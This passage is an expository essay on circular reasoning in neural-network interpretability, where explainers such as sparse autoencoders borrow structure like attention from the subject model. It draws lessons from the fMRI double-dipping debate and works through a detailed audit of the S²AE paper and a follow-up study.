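# Circularity when interpretability tools borrow structure from the model they explain

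## What it means for an interpretability finding to confirm itself

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network holds at each stage of its computation and which parts of that computation produce the output. The network under study is the *subject model*, and anything researchers fit or compute to describe it is an *explainer*. A large network has billions of internal numbers, and many different descriptions may fit them about equally well, so researchers often build a *prior*, a preference for some explanations over others, into the explainer. Sometimes they take that preference from the subject model itself. *Borrowed structure* is information from the model's own workings that shapes the explainer, apart from the data the explainer has to fit.

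Borrowing can be sensible because if a model already computes which patches of an image belong together, an explainer that ignores this loses information. But researchers may use the same information again at the end of a study to pick examples or compute a score, and a high score may then show only that the explainer's training worked. Statisticians call closely related errors circular analysis or double dipping. Brain-imaging researchers publicly debated these errors in 2009, and much of what they worked out applies to interpretability.

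### What the tools work with

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its *activations*. At the word "bank" in "The bank raised its rates", one layer of a language model might produce 4,000 of them, and they would differ from those it produces at "bank" in a sentence about a river.

*Attention* is the step where a transformer, the usual design for language models and many image models, mixes information between positions. An *attention weight* is the share that one image patch or token (a word or piece of a word) gives to another in the mix. A weight of 0.7 from "its" to "bank" means that 70 per cent of the weight at "its" goes to "bank".

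A *gradient* measures how fast the output changes when one number inside the model or in its input changes slightly. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the model's score for the answer "finance" by 0.03, the gradient at that point is about 3.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, has its own direction and an activation on each input. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, perhaps 40 would be active on the word "bank", including one that is active mostly on words about money.

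A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the activations encode the property, but, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out, it does not show that the model uses that information.

*Attribution* gives each part of the input or each internal component a score for how much it contributed to an output. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a heatmap that highlights the ears in a photograph of a cat, which leads the viewer to conclude that ears matter most to the network's decision.

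### Reading, shaping and scoring

Suppose a researcher wants to know which words a language model relied on when it judged a film review to be positive. She trains an explainer that takes in the model's activations and marks five words in each review. So far she is only *reading* the subject model. This isn't circular, and every white-box tool (one with access to a model's internals) does it.

Many sets of five words fit her data about equally well, so she adds a penalty that grows when the marked words differ from the words with the largest attention weights. She is now also *shaping* the explainer with the subject model. She then reports that the marked words match the high-attention words 80 per cent of the time, and concludes that her explainer finds the words the model relied on. This step is *scoring* with the subject model, and it is a mistake because the penalty would have produced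 the 80 per cent match whether or not the model relies on the words it attends to.

An interpretability finding can confirm itself only if the same source of information both shapes the tool and scores it. Suppose a researcher trains an explainer to mark the words behind a model's verdict, with a penalty for disagreeing with the model's attention. If she then scores the explainer by its agreement with attention, the result is circular. If she drops the penalty, agreement becomes mildly interesting, because nothing in the training forced it. She could also keep the penalty and score the explainer by deleting the marked words and checking whether the verdict flips, which is a test the explainer could fail. This test still uses the subject model, but it doesn't score the explainer against the attention signal that shaped it. Researchers therefore need to check separately whether training and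 scoring use the same model and whether they use the same signal from it.

Eighty per cent agreement is good evidence that the penalty did its job, which anyone who builds such a tool needs to check. The problem arises when a researcher uses the same score to support a claim about what the model relied on. A researcher can make the same mistake without a number by filling a figure with the reviews on which the explainer and attention agree best, since choosing them amounts to scoring the explainer by eye.

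### When a test carries no information

Whatever the tool, a test is uninformative about a claim C when it is about as likely to pass if C is true as if C is false, so that P(pass | C) is close to P(pass | not C). By Bayes' rule, the odds on C after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities, so a ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged.

Suppose the researcher starts at even odds that her explainer finds the words the model relied on. With a strong penalty, the agreement test might pass 97 per cent of the time if she is right and 95 per cent of the time if she is wrong. A pass raises her confidence from 50 per cent to only 50.5. If the deletion test passes 80 per cent of the time when she is right and 10 per cent when she is wrong, a pass raises her confidence from 50 per cent to 89.

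A *circular test* is one that a finding would pass about as often if it were false as if it were true, because the test and the finding share a source. The definition mentions the shared source to exclude tests that are uninformative only because they are too easy, which can be fixed by making them harder. Leavitt and Morcos make the same point when they criticize some attribution methods for giving researchers "the answer we wanted to hear" whether or not it was true.

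In the simplest case, a finding can confirm itself through noise alone, without borrowed structure. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents and a researcher wants to know which respond to sentences about money. She labels 20 sentences by hand, correlates every latent with the label, and keeps the ten with the highest correlations. Suppose also that the latents are all unrelated to money and take random values on each sentence.

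The correlation between two unrelated quantities, measured over n cases, scatters around zero with a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 sentences. About one value in a hundred lies more than 2.3 standard errors above zero, so around ten of the 1,000 latents will exceed 0.52 by luck. She keeps those ten, and their average correlation is about 0.58. If she combines them into a single "money score", it correlates with the label at about 0.9, because adding them partly cancels the errors but preserves the lucky agreement with the label. With a larger dictionary of 16,000 latents, the ten best would all exceed roughly 0.67.

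The effect disappears on 20 new sentences, where the expected correlation is zero for each of the ten latents and for the combined score. In terms of the definition, an average correlation above 0.5 on the original sentences was almost certain whether or not the latents track money. On new sentences, even an average above 0.15 would occur by chance only about one time in fifty.

The choice of latents overfit to chance patterns in one sample. Testing the latents on that sample is circular because the same patterns influence both the choice and the test. Fresh data does not repeat those patterns, so testing on it avoids this circularity.

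Circularity from borrowed structure is harder to remove than overfitting because it persists on new data. If the film researcher runs her explainer on 10,000 reviews it has never seen, the agreement might fall only from 80 to 79 per cent, because the subject model computes attention weights on those reviews too and the explainer has learned to follow attention. That result would rule out overfitting, but it would not support the claim that the model relied on the marked words, since the agreement would be just as high if it had not.

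A wrong prior is a different fault from circularity. If a researcher assumes that important words always stand next to each other, and they don't, her explainer will be worse than it could have been, and a sound test will show this. Circularity is a flaw in the test, and it can occur just as easily when the prior is correct. If attention does mark the words the model relied on, her conclusion is true, but a circular test gives her no evidence for it.

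### Double dipping in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. It divides the image into about 40,000 to 500,000 small cubes called voxels. Searching for voxels that correlate with a personality trait involves the same arithmetic as the search through 1,000 latents, but with more candidates and often fewer cases.

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) investigated published correlations that seemed too high, such as .88 and in one case .96, between activity in a brain region and a score for some emotion or trait. Personality scales seldom have a reliability above .8 and fMRI measures seldom above .7, so noise limits the correlation one should expect to √(.8 × .7), or about .74, even where the underlying relation is perfect. Vul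 and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations, and got details for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the behavioural score, kept those that passed a threshold (or only the best one), and reported the correlation in the chosen voxels from the same data.

The critics showed that this procedure produces high correlations and tidy scatterplots from simulated noise. As a mock investment tip, they also compared the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 New York Stock Exchange securities over ten trading days, kept the securities that matched best, and got an average correlation of −.87.

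The practice also occurred in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, reviewed the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 and too little detail to judge in another 20. They also re-ran an analysis whose circularity is easy to miss. Subjects had viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The analysis kept the voxels that distinguished any two conditions across all scanning runs, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. It decoded both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did equally well when random numbers replaced the brain data.

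The analysis split the data into training and test runs too late, after using both to choose the voxels. Once Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real data, the task result disappeared, while the object result fell to about 75 per cent and stayed significant. The faulty analysis had therefore shown one real effect and one spurious effect as equally strong. Someone who picks SAE latents on a whole data set before setting aside a test portion makes the same mistake.

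Sorting data can create a false effect, just as selecting it can. In another of their simulations, 500 channels of pure noise, grouped by the condition each seemed to prefer, produced seven clean and highly significant tuning curves. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a related case, in which neurons show no overall change after a manipulation but seem to change once researchers group them by their activity before it. Plotting the average activity of latents, sorted by the category on which each is most active, risks the same error.

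Both groups of critics recommended keeping selection independent of measurement. Vul and colleagues suggested either defining the region without looking at the behavioural scores, or selecting voxels on half of the runs and measuring the correlation on the other half. Kriegeskorte and colleagues preferred to avoid selection where possible by testing the whole brain and correcting for the number of tests. Researchers who do select and use cross-validation have to repeat the selection inside every fold. In principle, researchers could also adjust the statistics for the selection step, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no example in their field.

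Responding to the criticism of their work in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that the critics had misdescribed the method, though they did not defend the correlations as accurate. They described a whole-brain regression as a single valid step that finds where a reliable correlation exists. They put the inflation at a modest .12 or so and reported simulations in which noise alone rarely produced large correlations in samples of typical size. In an interview with Lehrer, *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, Lieberman compared these studies to asking at which colleges psychology grades run higher than sociology grades, which he considered a legitimate question. He said the mistake would be to pick out the students who did better in psychology and conclude from them that the courses differ.

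Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.’s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, separated inference (is there an effect here?) from estimation (how large is it?). With a properly corrected threshold, the surviving voxels are mostly or entirely real, so they considered the pure-noise examples irrelevant. They also argued that the ceiling of .74 applies to the true correlation, not to the correlation in a given sample. With 25 subjects the standard error is about .2, so an observed .9 is compatible with a true .7.

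Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”*, accepted that a corrected whole-brain test is a valid way to detect an effect, but replied that researchers had also used the sizes of the reported correlations. A 2005 article co-written by Lieberman, for example, compared a brain measure that accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in an outcome with a questionnaire that accounted for 16 per cent. In the one reanalysis the critics knew of, cross-validation reduced a correlation from about .81 to about .56, and the variance explained from 66 per cent to 31. The statisticians Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, largely agreed that proper correction keeps the detection sound but leaves the reported correlation "radically inflated". The following year, Vul and Nichols,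 one of the commentators, both contributed to *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010).

Under the likelihood definition, both sides could be partly right. If C is "some voxel here correlates with the trait", the test is informative, because a corrected threshold holds the chance of a false pass to 5 per cent. But the same test is circular if C is "the correlation is about .8". In a sample of a dozen people, only voxels with an observed correlation of roughly .8 or more pass a strict threshold, so a figure near .8 would appear even if the true value were .5.

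Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider a test independent of the selection if, when there is no real effect, the selection's outcome carries no information about the test's outcome. They compare such a test to a second expert opinion, which may agree with the first but must rest on a separate judgement. In brain imaging, a new scan is usually enough because its noise is new. Borrowed structure, however, is signal, and the subject model produces it again on every new input. Splitting the data therefore doesn't remove the circularity, but it still matters whether the test would pass if the claim were false.

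A later critique from neuroscience is closer to this situation. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, objects to analyses that present existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimates that the problem has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. More scans would not solve this problem either. Rubinov recommends building existing knowledge into a benchmark model and testing whether the proposed discovery goes beyond it. For an explainer with borrowed structure, the equivalent benchmark would contain only the borrowed signal.

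### Questions to put to a finding

Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise researchers not to ask how a selection could possibly bias their results, but how they can be sure that it cannot. The effects of selection are hard to foresee, and a failure to imagine the bias is weak evidence of its absence. The same burden of proof suits a finding made with borrowed structure, and a reader can apply it through these questions, in this order:

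1. What did the researchers take from the subject model, and where does it come back? If an SAE's penalty groups latents by attention, for instance, does attention also decide which latents count as successes?
2. If the prior came from gradients, outputs or activations, how much of the finding could it have produced by itself?
3. Does the borrowed signal mean what the researchers take it to mean? A large attention weight, in particular, may not mark what the model relied on.
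4. Could a probe or a trained explainer have learned the answer from its own training, without the subject model having computed it?
5. Does the finding still appear when the same procedure runs on a network with random weights, or when key parts of the explainer hold random values?
6. Does a prior of the same form and strength, built from uninformative structure, do just as well?
7. Is there evidence for the claim that does not depend on the borrowed signal at all?
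8. Given the answers, how strong a claim do the results support?

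## Tracing borrowed structure through a sparse autoencoder trained on attention groups

Structure borrowed from the model can enter a study in one step and reappear several steps later under a different name, so a reader has to trace it through the whole study. A sparse autoencoder published in July 2026 is a good example to practise on because its developers describe nearly every step.

*When structured sparse autoencoders learn consistent concepts across modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) introduced the Structured Sparse Autoencoder (S²AE), trained on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model cuts an image into a grid of patches and processes each patch much as it processes a word. In an ordinary SAE trained on such a model, a single latent often fires on disconnected parts of an image, such as a person's hat and bits of their black suit. To encourage each latent to cover one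 whole object or area, Liao and colleagues gave the SAE a map of which patches belong together, derived from the model's own attention.

At layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, the experiments compared S²AE with an ordinary SAE that had no map. Each SAE had 114,688 latents, with at most 256 active on any patch or token.

### From attention weights to regions

The map starts with the attention weights between image patches, averaged over all L layers of the model: Ā = (1/L) Σ Aˡ. Attention has a direction, so patch 7 may give patch 12 a weight of 0.03 and get only 0.01 back. Adding the two directions gives one value, 0.04, for the pair. Liao and colleagues then reverse the sign, so that more attention means a shorter distance, and rescale each row of values to run from 0 to 1:

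dᴬ = Norm(−(Ā + Āᵀ))

Regions built from this distance alone contained stray patches far away from the rest. The researchers therefore multiplied in a spatial distance dˢ, which counts steps across and down the grid and also runs from 0 to 1:

d = dᴬ × (dˢ)^0.02

An exponent of 0.02 almost completely flattens the spatial distance. On a 20-by-20 grid, a corner patch lies 1 step from its neighbour and 38 steps from the opposite corner, so dˢ is 0.026 for the neighbour and 1 for the opposite corner. Raised to the power 0.02, these become 0.93 and 1. Being neighbours shortens a distance by only about 7 per cent, and attention accounts for the remaining differences. Position may still decide many close comparisons, because most pairs of patches probably give each other very little attention and so lie at nearly the same attention distance.

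The last step is agglomerative clustering. Every patch starts as its own cluster, and the procedure keeps merging the two closest clusters until 20 regions remain. Liao and colleagues cite *Agglomerative Token Clustering* (Haurum, Escalera and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same bottom-up merging to reduce the number of redundant tokens a vision model has to process.

Because attention is averaged over all layers, the SAE for layer 5 learns from regions that depend on attention in every later layer. If its latents follow whole objects, the information must have been present at layer 5, but the SAE emphasised it partly because of computation in later layers. All four SAEs also use the same regions for a given image, so similar results at the four layers are weaker confirmation than four independent results would be.

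### What the penalties charge for

The usual sparsity penalty, the L1 norm, adds up the absolute values of all the activations. Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2011) explain in *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* that it selects each variable individually, regardless of how the variables are related. The *group lasso* uses these relations by sorting the variables into groups fixed in advance. It takes the square root of the summed squares within each group and adds up the results, which tends to keep or drop all the variables in a group together.

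In S²AE the groups are the regions. Liao and colleagues first replace each activation with 1 if the latent fires on a patch and 0 if it doesn't, so the group penalty depends on where a latent fires but not on how strongly. For each latent and region, they then take the square root of the sum of squares of these values over the region's patches. The penalty adds up the results over all latents and averages over regions.

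*Exclusive sparsity* makes the members of a group compete with each other. Campbell and Allen (2015), in *Within Group Variable Selection through the Exclusive Lasso*, trace it to work from 2010 and call it, loosely, the opposite of the group lasso. The penalty adds up the sizes of a group's members and squares the total, so a second active member adds more to the penalty than the first. Their example is an index fund that should hold a few stocks from every financial sector. The penalty reduces the number of stocks in each sector but tends not to remove a whole sector. In S²AE, the 20 regions form the group for each latent. S²AE adds up the latent's activity across regions, squares the total, and averages over latents.

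*Combined Group and Exclusive Sparsity for Deep Neural Networks* (Yoon and Hwang, 2017) had already applied the two penalties together to a network's weights to make the network smaller. Liao and colleagues applied the pair to the activations of an SAE instead.

If one latent fires on all four patches of a region, the group penalty is √4 = 2. If four different latents fire on one patch each, it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Plain L1 gives 4 in both cases. Under exclusive sparsity, the penalty is (1 + 1)² = 4 for one latent that fires on a single patch in each of two regions, and 1 + 1 = 2 for two latents that each fire on a single patch in one region. The table compares some patterns with four firings in total, omitting the constants that weight and average the penalties.

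| Pattern of four firings | Plain L1 | Group penalty | Exclusive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent fills a four-patch region | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Four latents fire on one patch each of the same region | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One latent fires on two patches in each of two regions | 4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| One latent fires on one patch in each of four regions | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The group penalty adds little when a latent spreads within a region where it is already active, while the exclusive penalty adds a lot when the latent becomes active in another region. The exclusive penalty alone is the same whether one latent fills a region or four latents each cover one patch of it, as the first two rows show.

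Neither penalty depends on what a region contains. Suppose a 4-by-4 image has a cat in the left half and a sofa in the right half, but the map wrongly divides it into top and bottom regions. A latent that marks the cat fires on four patches in each region, so its group penalty is 4 and its exclusive penalty is 16. A latent that marks the top half, mixing half the cat with half the sofa, has penalties of only 2.8 and 8. The SAE also has to reconstruct the activations, which limits how much a bad map can affect its latents, but both penalties are lower for latents that fill whatever regions the researchers supply.

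Whether this kind of prior helps therefore depends on the map. Bach and colleagues report benefits from the group lasso when the block structure is relevant to the problem. *The Benefit of Group Sparsity* (Huang and Zhang, 2009) finds that the group lasso beats the plain lasso when the true signal falls neatly into a few groups, but can do worse when the signal fits the groups only weakly.

### Where the regions come back

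Liao and colleagues use the regions as "endogenous" ground truth, meaning correct answers that come from inside the model. They compare the patches on which each latent fires with each region using *intersection over union* (IoU), the overlap of two areas divided by the total area they cover. If a latent fires on eight patches and six of them are inside an eight-patch region, the overlap is six patches out of a total of ten, so the IoU is 0.6. The *mIoU* is the mean, over active latents, of each latent's best score across the 20 regions. On 5,000 images, S²AE had a higher mIoU than the ordinary SAE at all four layers, by an average of 6.06 per cent.

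The rise in mIoU shows that the activations carry some trace of which region a patch belongs to, and that the penalties made the latents follow it. Without that trace, the encoder could not fill regions on a new image, because it works on one patch at a time and has no access to the map. The trace is unsurprising, since the model computes its attention from its activations. The same rise could appear if attention grouped patches by colour or by position in the frame, as long as the activations record these properties. As a test of the claim that S²AE's latents match visual concepts better, mIoU is circular. Retraining with deliberately false regions would show how much of the rise other maps can produce, and scoring against outlines drawn by people would remove the shared source.

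The ordinary SAE wasn't trained to fill the regions, so its mIoU with them, 0.524 in one of the experiments, could be informative. It would need a baseline first, because taking the best of 20 regions can give a fairly high score even to a latent that doesn't distinguish between them. If one background region covers half of an image, a latent that fires on every patch scores 0.5.

An ablation, in which the researchers switched the penalties on and off, shows which penalty produces the overlap:

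| Penalties | mIoU with the regions | Consistency within regions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

Exclusive sparsity accounts for all of the gain in mIoU, and adding the group penalty slightly reduces that gain. The right-hand column uses IoU to measure how consistently patches in the same region activate the same latents. Liao and colleagues describe the combination as balanced because the group penalty brings this consistency back up from 0.080 to 0.153. But an SAE with no structure scores 0.199, so by the researchers' own measure the finished tool is worse than an ordinary SAE at making each region activate a shared set of latents, which was one of their stated aims.

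The low consistency score may be partly because exclusive sparsity does not reward a latent for filling a region, as the table of penalties shows. Exclusive sparsity also suppresses latents that fire all over an image, which lowers the score because every pair of patches shares those latents. A high score would have been weak evidence, as a high mIoU would be, because the score uses the same regions as the penalties. A low score is more informative because this overlap biased the test towards a high one.

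The regions also affect, less visibly, which images the researchers use to interpret each latent. A common method is to collect the images on which a latent fires most strongly and look for what they share. Liao and colleagues instead rank images by mean activation multiplied by the best IoU with a region. An image with an activation of 5 and an IoU of 0.3 scores 1.5, so it ranks below one with an activation of 2.5 and an IoU of 0.7, which scores 1.75. A vision-language model describes the active patches in each of the top ten images, and a language model summarises the descriptions as a concept, with instructions to ignore up to two that don't fit.

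The researchers present this ranking as a way to filter out "spurious activations", in which a latent fires on scattered or unrelated patches. But such activations are also the main evidence that a latent does not stand for a single concept. For example, the researchers show three images, in order of increasing activation, for a latent that they associate with rice. The weakest activation covers the rice neatly, while the strongest falls on the background of a shelf that resembles the rice in colour. Someone who ranked the images by activation alone might have wondered whether the latent stood for a colour or texture. Ranking by overlap with attention regions moves the image with the strongest activation down the list, which makes the latent look more like a concept than its activations suggest.

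Liao and colleagues also selected the latents in the comparison figures, picking the one with the highest IoU from each SAE for each region shown. S²AE's latent has the higher IoU in every case, for example by covering a hat without the suit or more of a banana. Because the figures show only each SAE's best match, they illustrate the mIoU result but add no separate evidence about typical latents.

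The exponent of 0.02 came from a test with the same limitation. A patch's *silhouette score* is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to other patches in its region and b is its average distance to patches in the nearest other region. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6, and a score near 1 means the regions are well separated. Liao and colleagues computed one score from attention distances and another from spatial distances, averaging each over 50 samples. Raising the exponent improved the spatial score and lowered the attention score, so they chose a value where the two balanced. This is a reasonable way to choose the exponent, but it cannot show that the resulting regions correspond to objects, because both scores use the same distances that were used to form the regions.

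### The case for the model's own regions

Liao and colleagues justify using attention in all these places by arguing that an SAE should describe how the model divides up an image, which may differ from how a person would. They say that regions drawn from the model's attention reflect its own "object-level" logic, so latents that match those regions come from how the model represents the world rather than from accidents of SAE training. On this argument, scoring latents against human outlines would test how well they match a person's way of dividing the image.

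The argument is fair if attention regions capture what the model treats as an object, which needs separate evidence. It also changes the claim to "these latents follow the model's attention." mIoU can support that claim, and the SAE's training explains why it would hold. The researchers go further when they write about semantic alignment and noise suppression, and those claims need evidence independent of the attention regions.

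Some of the supporting results don't use the regions. The explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, stays above 99 per cent with the penalties. S²AE also uses only 180 to 215 latents per patch or token, compared with 256 for the ordinary SAE. Both results are useful for deploying the tool because they show that the extra structure reduces accuracy very little. They don't show that the new latents are the right ones. The ordinary SAE reconstructs the activations about equally well, so the choice between the two descriptions rests largely on the prior rather than the data. The drop in active latents is also expected, because the penalties discourage firing.

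Liao and colleagues' most interesting evidence comes from language. The penalties apply only to image patches, but some latents fire on both images and text, and the text that activates these multimodal latents became more uniform in meaning at all four layers. The researchers selected the text by activation alone, without using the regions. They take this to mean that dividing images more cleanly also clarifies the concepts that images and text share.

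### Scores from a separate model

The language result depends on the *monosemanticity score*, which measures how much the inputs that activate a latent resemble each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for images. A separate image model turns each image into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with the most weight on pairs in which both images strongly activate the latent. A latent that fires only on koalas scores high, while one that fires on both mobile phones and rulers scores low. Liao and colleagues computed the vectors with SigLIP2, an image and text encoder outside the model under study, so the score is the study's best candidate for an independent check on the visual latents.

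They sorted latents into vision-only, language-only and multimodal, depending on whether the interpreting models could summarise a concept from the images, the text or both. The vision score rose at all four layers for multimodal latents, but for vision-only latents it rose only at layer 5 and fell at layers 10, 15 and 20. The vision-only share of latents grew, for example from 18.5 to 50.2 per cent at layer 10. The average gain of 2.37 per cent in monosemanticity reported in the abstract covers only the multimodal latents.

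The published averages and shares are enough to compute a pooled score for all latents with a visual concept. For S²AE at layer 10, this score is (0.482 × 0.534 + 0.502 × 0.445) / (0.482 + 0.502) = 0.489. The last column below gives these pooled scores, which Liao and colleagues do not report. Each cell gives the ordinary SAE first and S²AE second.

| Layer | Multimodal share | Vision score, multimodal | Vision-only share | Vision score, vision-only | Pooled vision score |
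|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 0.510 → 0.546 | 17.8% → 26.3% | 0.495 → 0.517 | 0.507 → 0.538 |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 0.501 → 0.534 | 18.5% → 50.2% | 0.487 → 0.445 | 0.498 → 0.489 |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 0.492 → 0.518 | 27.2% → 58.1% | 0.479 → 0.441 | 0.488 → 0.473 |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 0.490 → 0.501 | 27.2% → 42.3% | 0.470 → 0.454 | 0.484 → 0.481 |

Overall, the visual latents became more uniform at layer 5 and slightly less uniform at the other three layers. The calculation assumes that each published score is a plain average over all the latents in its category, that the shares describe those same latents, and that every latent should count equally. The paper gives no standard errors, so the drop of 0.003 at layer 20 may be noise.

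Most of the drop comes from the changed mix. If S²AE had kept the ordinary SAE's proportions of multimodal and vision-only latents, its pooled score would have risen at every layer, for example to 0.517 at layer 10. But a gain within each category may not be a real improvement either, because the penalties changed the mix, and sorting latents into categories after training can produce a gain by itself. For example, ten multimodal latents, five with a vision score of 0.55 and five with 0.45, average 0.50. If four of the weaker ones stop responding clearly to text, they become vision-only, and the average of the remaining six rises to 0.53 even though no latent has become more monosemantic. The four also pull the vision-only average down towards 0.45. The layer 10 results look much like this, but the published averages aren't enough to tell whether this is what happened.

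The same caution applies to the language scores. Weighted by share, they rise at every layer, from 0.868 to 0.903 at layer 10, for example. But the proportion of latents with any language concept at that layer fell from 81.5 to 49.8 per cent, so the higher average may reflect the smaller set of latents that still have one. The claim about consistency between images and text changes even more. Among multimodal latents at layer 10, the proportion whose visual and textual concepts agree at least somewhat rose from 32.7 to 36.6 per cent. But as a proportion of all interpretable latents, these fell from about 25 to 18 per cent. This second proportion also fell at layers 15 and 20, and rose slightly only at layer 5.

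The vision scores come from SigLIP2, which has no connection with the attention regions but scores only the images it is given. Liao and colleagues state that only the images with the highest product of activation and IoU go forward to interpretation, that they stored the top ten per modality, and that they computed the monosemanticity scores on these reference samples. The appendix gives the figure of ten and does not describe a separate selection for scoring. On the most natural reading, the attention regions helped to choose the images that SigLIP2 scored.

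Choosing images by IoU departs from the score's original design. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses a large and varied set of unseen images because a fixed number of top images suits some latents better than others. Choosing by IoU could bias the comparison in either direction, but it seems more likely to help S²AE, because the penalties trained its latents to fill regions. If so, the falls at the deeper layers are harder to dismiss than the rise at layer 5.

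The changes in average vision score in S²AE are also small, all below 0.1. In the user study behind the score, people chose the more focused of two sets of images. They agreed with the score 93.5 per cent of the time when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7 per cent when they differed by less than 0.1, where guessing would give 50. A shift of 0.03 in an average over thousands of latents can be real, but a person comparing one latent from each SAE would seldom notice a difference that small.

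### The same penalties in another tool

A second group, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), has since reused the method and tested it differently. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* presents their system, MOSAIC, which uses SAE latents to trace a model's answers back to influential training examples. They adapted S²AE's regions and both penalties, added a correction for region size, and trained on Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller model. They ran their ablation on VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people.

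They also noticed that the raw monosemanticity score depends strongly on how much of the image a latent covers. To correct for this, they use an outside image model, DINOv2, to score the patches on which a latent fires, then subtract the score of an equally large random set of patches from the same images. S²AE's published scores don't include this correction. Its penalties change how much of an image a latent covers, so some of the rise or fall in those scores may come from coverage alone.

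With the structure penalties alone, the average area covered by a latent fell from 31.2 to 12.0 per cent of the image. The corrected monosemanticity score also fell, from 0.0139 to 0.0049, as did the score for *causal grounding*, from 0.048 to 0.012. To test causal grounding, Yao and colleagues switch off a latent on the patches where it fires, measure how much worse the model predicts the word most associated with it, and compare the effect with that of a control latent. The share of latents that respond about equally to images and text dropped from 22.5 to 5.5 per cent, similar to the loss of multimodal latents in S²AE.

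Unlike mIoU, these tests are independent of the regions, which are used neither to score the latents nor to select the images. They suggest that the penalties made latents smaller and tidier without making them more meaningful. The evidence is limited because the model and the exact penalties differ from S²AE's. The corrected score also leaves out latents that typically cover a quarter of the image or more, so the averages before and after may describe different sets of latents.

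Yao and colleagues got better results when they added another objective, which aligns phrases in the text with regions in the image. The full method raised the corrected score to 0.0214 and causal grounding to 0.084, both well above the ordinary SAE's scores. This objective also borrows from attention, since it treats the region that gets the most attention for each phrase as the correct match. Even so, the gains are not circular, because neither test measures agreement with attention. Yao and colleagues list the reliance on attention as a limitation, because attention may be noisy or incomplete, and suggest objectives that don't use it.

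### An audit table

A reader can trace any explainer with borrowed structure in the same way. The first step is to list each signal taken from the subject model and the step at which it enters training. The reader can then search the rest of the study for every later use of those signals, including in the choice of examples, figures and settings, and note which claims depend on each use. The search needs to extend beyond the evaluation sections, because the later use with the widest effects in S²AE is the rule for choosing images, which appears in the method section. A result that doesn't depend on any later use can count as separate evidence, though it may still support only a modest claim.

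| Source | Point of entry | Point of return | Claims affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention regions | Group and exclusive penalties | Ground truth for mIoU | Latents align better with visual concepts |
| Attention regions | Group and exclusive penalties | Consistency of latents within regions | Patches of one region share latents (the score fell below the ordinary SAE's) |
| Attention regions | Group and exclusive penalties | Ranking of reference images by activation times IoU | Names of latents, sorting into multimodal and vision-only, agreement between images and text, vision monosemanticity |
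| Attention regions | Group and exclusive penalties | Choice of latents for comparison figures | Masks are cleaner and more complete |
| Attention and patch distances | Construction of the regions | Silhouette scores used to set the exponent | An exponent of 0.02 gives the best regions |
| Attention from later layers | Average over all layers | Comparisons between layers | What an early layer represents, and agreement across layers |
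| Attention regions | Group and exclusive penalties | None in explained variance | Reconstruction stays accurate |
| Attention regions | Group and exclusive penalties | Only through the sorting of latents, for language monosemanticity | Structure in images also tidies the language side |

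## Priors taken from gradients, outputs and activations

S²AE borrowed the subject model's attention to decide where its latents should fire. Researchers can also borrow the model's gradients, output probabilities or activations. Gradients and outputs are more directly connected to what the model does than attention is, which strengthens the case for borrowing them. But they are also closer to the scores researchers usually use to judge an SAE, so a good score may be weaker evidence that the SAE explains the model well.

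### What reconstruction leaves out

Researchers usually train an SAE to minimize the squared error in reconstructing activations. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) argues that such an SAE may learn more about the data set than about the network. Suppose activations differ a lot between texts about football and texts about chess, but later layers don't use the difference. The SAE will still use latents to represent it, because leaving it out would cause a large error. Another direction might vary only slightly and yet decide whether the next word is "is" or "are", and the SAE can leave that one out with little increase in error. With a large enough dictionary, the SAE could even give every training example its own latent, which would reconstruct the data without describing any of the network's computation.

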